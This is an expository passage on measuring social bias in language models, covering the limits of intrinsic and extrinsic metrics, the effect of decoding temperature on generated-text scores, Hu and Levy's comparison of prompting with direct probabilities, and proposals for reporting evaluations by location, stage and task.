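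Averaging over many occupations reduces the random error in some scores. If all 40 occupations in the tests by Lum and colleagues had the gap in this example, the standard error of the average would be only about 0.03 with 30 texts for each. But their neutrality score ignores the direction of each gap, so random errors do not cancel out. A perfectly balanced model might write 17 male texts and 13 female ones about bakers, and the reverse about lawyers, and both would count as imbalances. Such a model would score about 0.14 on average instead of 0 with 30 texts per occupation, and about 0.10 with the 64 that Lum and colleagues generated for the Flan-PaLM models. Counting texts and reading the probabilities give the same result if the sample is large enough, but in practice it may be too small.

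### What the decoding settings change

The argument also assumes that the software draws words with the probabilities the model computed. Often it does not, because the temperature, T, changes the probabilities first. If "he" and "she" are the only options:

probability of "he" at temperature T = 0.70^(1/T) ÷ (0.70^(1/T) + 0.30^(1/T))

At a temperature of 1, the probability of "he" stays at 0.70. At 0.5, it becomes 0.49 ÷ (0.49 + 0.09), or about 0.84, and the gap grows from 0.40 to about 0.69. If the software always takes the most probable word, every completion contains "he" and the gap is 1. Generating more text would only make the estimates of these larger gaps more precise.

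A researcher who knows the temperature can undo its effect. A temperature of 0.5 squares the odds, from 7:3 to 49:9, so taking the square root recovers the original odds. But if the software always takes the top word, the odds can't be recovered from the output, because a model that gives "he" a probability of 0.51 writes the same sentence as one that gives it 0.99.

Bias measured in generated text therefore reflects both the model and its decoding settings. Cao and colleagues point out more generally that extrinsic metrics describe only the combined system. This is a drawback for comparing two models but an advantage for judging a product, since its users receive text produced with those settings.

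The argument also doesn't apply to metrics computed from vectors, because different vectors can produce identical outputs. For example, a simple classifier might multiply each number in a word's vector by a weight and add up the results. The vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a cosine of 0. Doubling the first number in both gives (2, 1) and (2, −1), which have a cosine of 0.6. If a developer also halves the weight on the first number, the classifier's predictions stay the same. The original and rescaled vectors might have different WEAT scores, but no one could tell from the outputs which ones the classifier used.

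Lum and colleagues are right that word probabilities and sampled text can carry the same information. But vectors still differ from outputs, and a model still differs from the same model with particular settings.

### Asking a model about its own probabilities

Generating completions also differs from asking a model which word is likely to come next. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) illustrates this with the unfinished sentence "The keys to the cabinet". One can compare the probabilities of "is" and "are" as the next word, or quote the fragment in a prompt, ask what word is most likely to come next, and compare the probabilities of "is" and "are" as the answer. If a model's answers perfectly reflected its next-word predictions, both methods would give the same probabilities.

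Hu and Levy tested three Flan-T5 models and three models from the GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 series on four tasks. The tasks were to predict the last word of a sentence, choose between a plausible and an implausible ending ("The archer released the arrow" or "The archer released the interview"), judge whether a single sentence was good English, and pick the better of two sentences. For each task, they compared probabilities read directly from the model with its answers to three kinds of prompt.

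Direct probabilities nearly always gave the best results. Exceptions included a preliminary test of GPT-3.5 in Mandarin, in which prompts identified the better sentence 80% of the time and direct probabilities 60%. The correlation between the two methods tended to weaken as the task or prompt moved further from predicting the next word.

Hu and Levy relate this to the distinction in linguistics between competence, what a speaker knows, and performance, what the speaker does on a given occasion. A model that answers a prompt wrongly may have the relevant information but be unable to report it. For bias, this suggests that a model can answer that "he" and "she" are equally likely after "The surgeon said that" and still assign "he" a much higher probability. Lum and colleagues cite Hu and Levy's work as a reason standard benchmarks remain useful alongside more complex prompts.

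Applying the result to bias takes some care, because Hu and Levy tested knowledge of language, where a right answer shows which method does better. The strength of a stereotype has no right answer to check against, so we can conclude only that the two methods may disagree about it. Hu and Levy also used only prompts without solved examples, and they left out chat models because OpenAI did not provide word probabilities for them. Later training may have made models better at reporting their own predictions, or taught them to give neutral answers regardless of those predictions.

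### A spectrum, separate labels or new terms

Lum and colleagues propose replacing the intrinsic and extrinsic categories with a spectrum that runs from a model's embeddings to its most downstream use, after fine-tuning and instruction tuning. They admit that tests are hard to place on this spectrum, partly because one can turn word probabilities into generated text.

A single line also cannot order evaluations by both location and stage. A probe inside a fine-tuned classifier is nearer the intrinsic end than BBQ on a base model when ordered by location, but nearer the extrinsic end when ordered by stage. How realistic a test is is a separate question. Resnik and Lin warned in 2010 that even an extrinsic evaluation may be too far removed from real-world quality. For a search engine, they suggested treating the user as part of the system, having people look up answers to set questions, and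 recording how long they take and how satisfied they are.

Reporting location, stage and task separately avoids these conflicts. Two of the difficult cases would look like this:

| | Few-shot WinoBias on Llama 3 8B | Probe in an occupation classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Generated text | Internal vectors |
| Stage | After instruction tuning, with three solved examples in the prompt | After fine-tuning on biographies |
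| Task | Working out whom a pronoun refers to, in specially written sentences | None, as the probe only predicts gender |

For generated text, researchers should also report the decoding settings.

In 1994 Sparck Jones advised evaluators to "unpack" an evaluation into a series of questions, including whether it is intrinsic or extrinsic and, separately, whether it is "black box" or "glass box". *Coherent Approaches to Evaluation* explains that a black-box evaluation considers only inputs and outputs, while a glass-box evaluation examines the mechanisms between them. The second question therefore already covered where in a system to measure, and bias researchers later merged it with the first, which was about purpose. The questionnaire reproduced in *JUDGEBERT* (2025), a study of whether sentences preserve legal meaning, still has separate questions about whether an evaluation is intrinsic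 or extrinsic and whether its judgements are objective or subjective.

The third option is to drop the terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic". The survey *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (2023) sorts metrics by whether they use embeddings, probabilities or generated text. *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) adopts this grouping and describes metrics based on generated text as generally the most reliable. These names are clearer than the old terms and separate WEAT from StereoSet, but they indicate only where in the model the measurement is taken. BBQ can fall into the same group whether it is run on a base model or a chat model. A single multiple-choice question can also change groups, depending on whether researchers read the probability of each option or have the model write its choice.

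Abdullah X observes that researchers increasingly treat bias as a family of context-dependent measurements. This also supports using specific descriptions instead of two broad labels. Separate reporting is the best of the three proposals because it settles every case in the earlier table without requiring agreement on a definition. It takes more space and does not improve a poor metric. Researchers could still use "intrinsic" as shorthand, provided they state which definition they mean.

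### What internal measurements are still for

WEAT scores are a poor basis for choosing a model if they correlate only weakly with task bias. The weak correlation is less of a reason to stop examining models' internals, because internal measurements can serve purposes other than prediction.

If a recruitment classifier misses too many female surgeons, its error rates show the problem but not the cause. A probe like the one Orgad and colleagues used can help determine whether a fix changed more than the model's final layer.

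Internal measurements can also guide repairs, as when Karvonen and Marks edited activations to reduce bias in hiring decisions. Arzaghi and colleagues argue that training on human preferences mainly teaches models to avoid biased answers and leaves their associations unbalanced. They also point out that task data must be rebalanced for each application, whereas one change to the model could help several. Their experiments give this some support, since reducing the internal gap made most of the systems fairer, though often only slightly.

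For this use, an internal score has to identify something a developer can change to improve results on the task. It does not have to rank models correctly. The developer also needs to test the result separately, because a repair aimed at one score can lower that score and leave the bias in place, as Gonen and Goldberg found. Sparck Jones noted that even with detailed tests, it is hard to link one part of a system to the merits its users perceive.

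Looking for bias inside a model requires access to its probabilities or vectors. Hu and Levy report that two days before a conference accepted their paper, OpenAI stopped letting users obtain the probabilities of arbitrary words from one of its GPT-3.5 models. When a company withholds both probabilities and vectors, outside auditors can still measure how the system behaves, but only the company can look for the cause inside the model.
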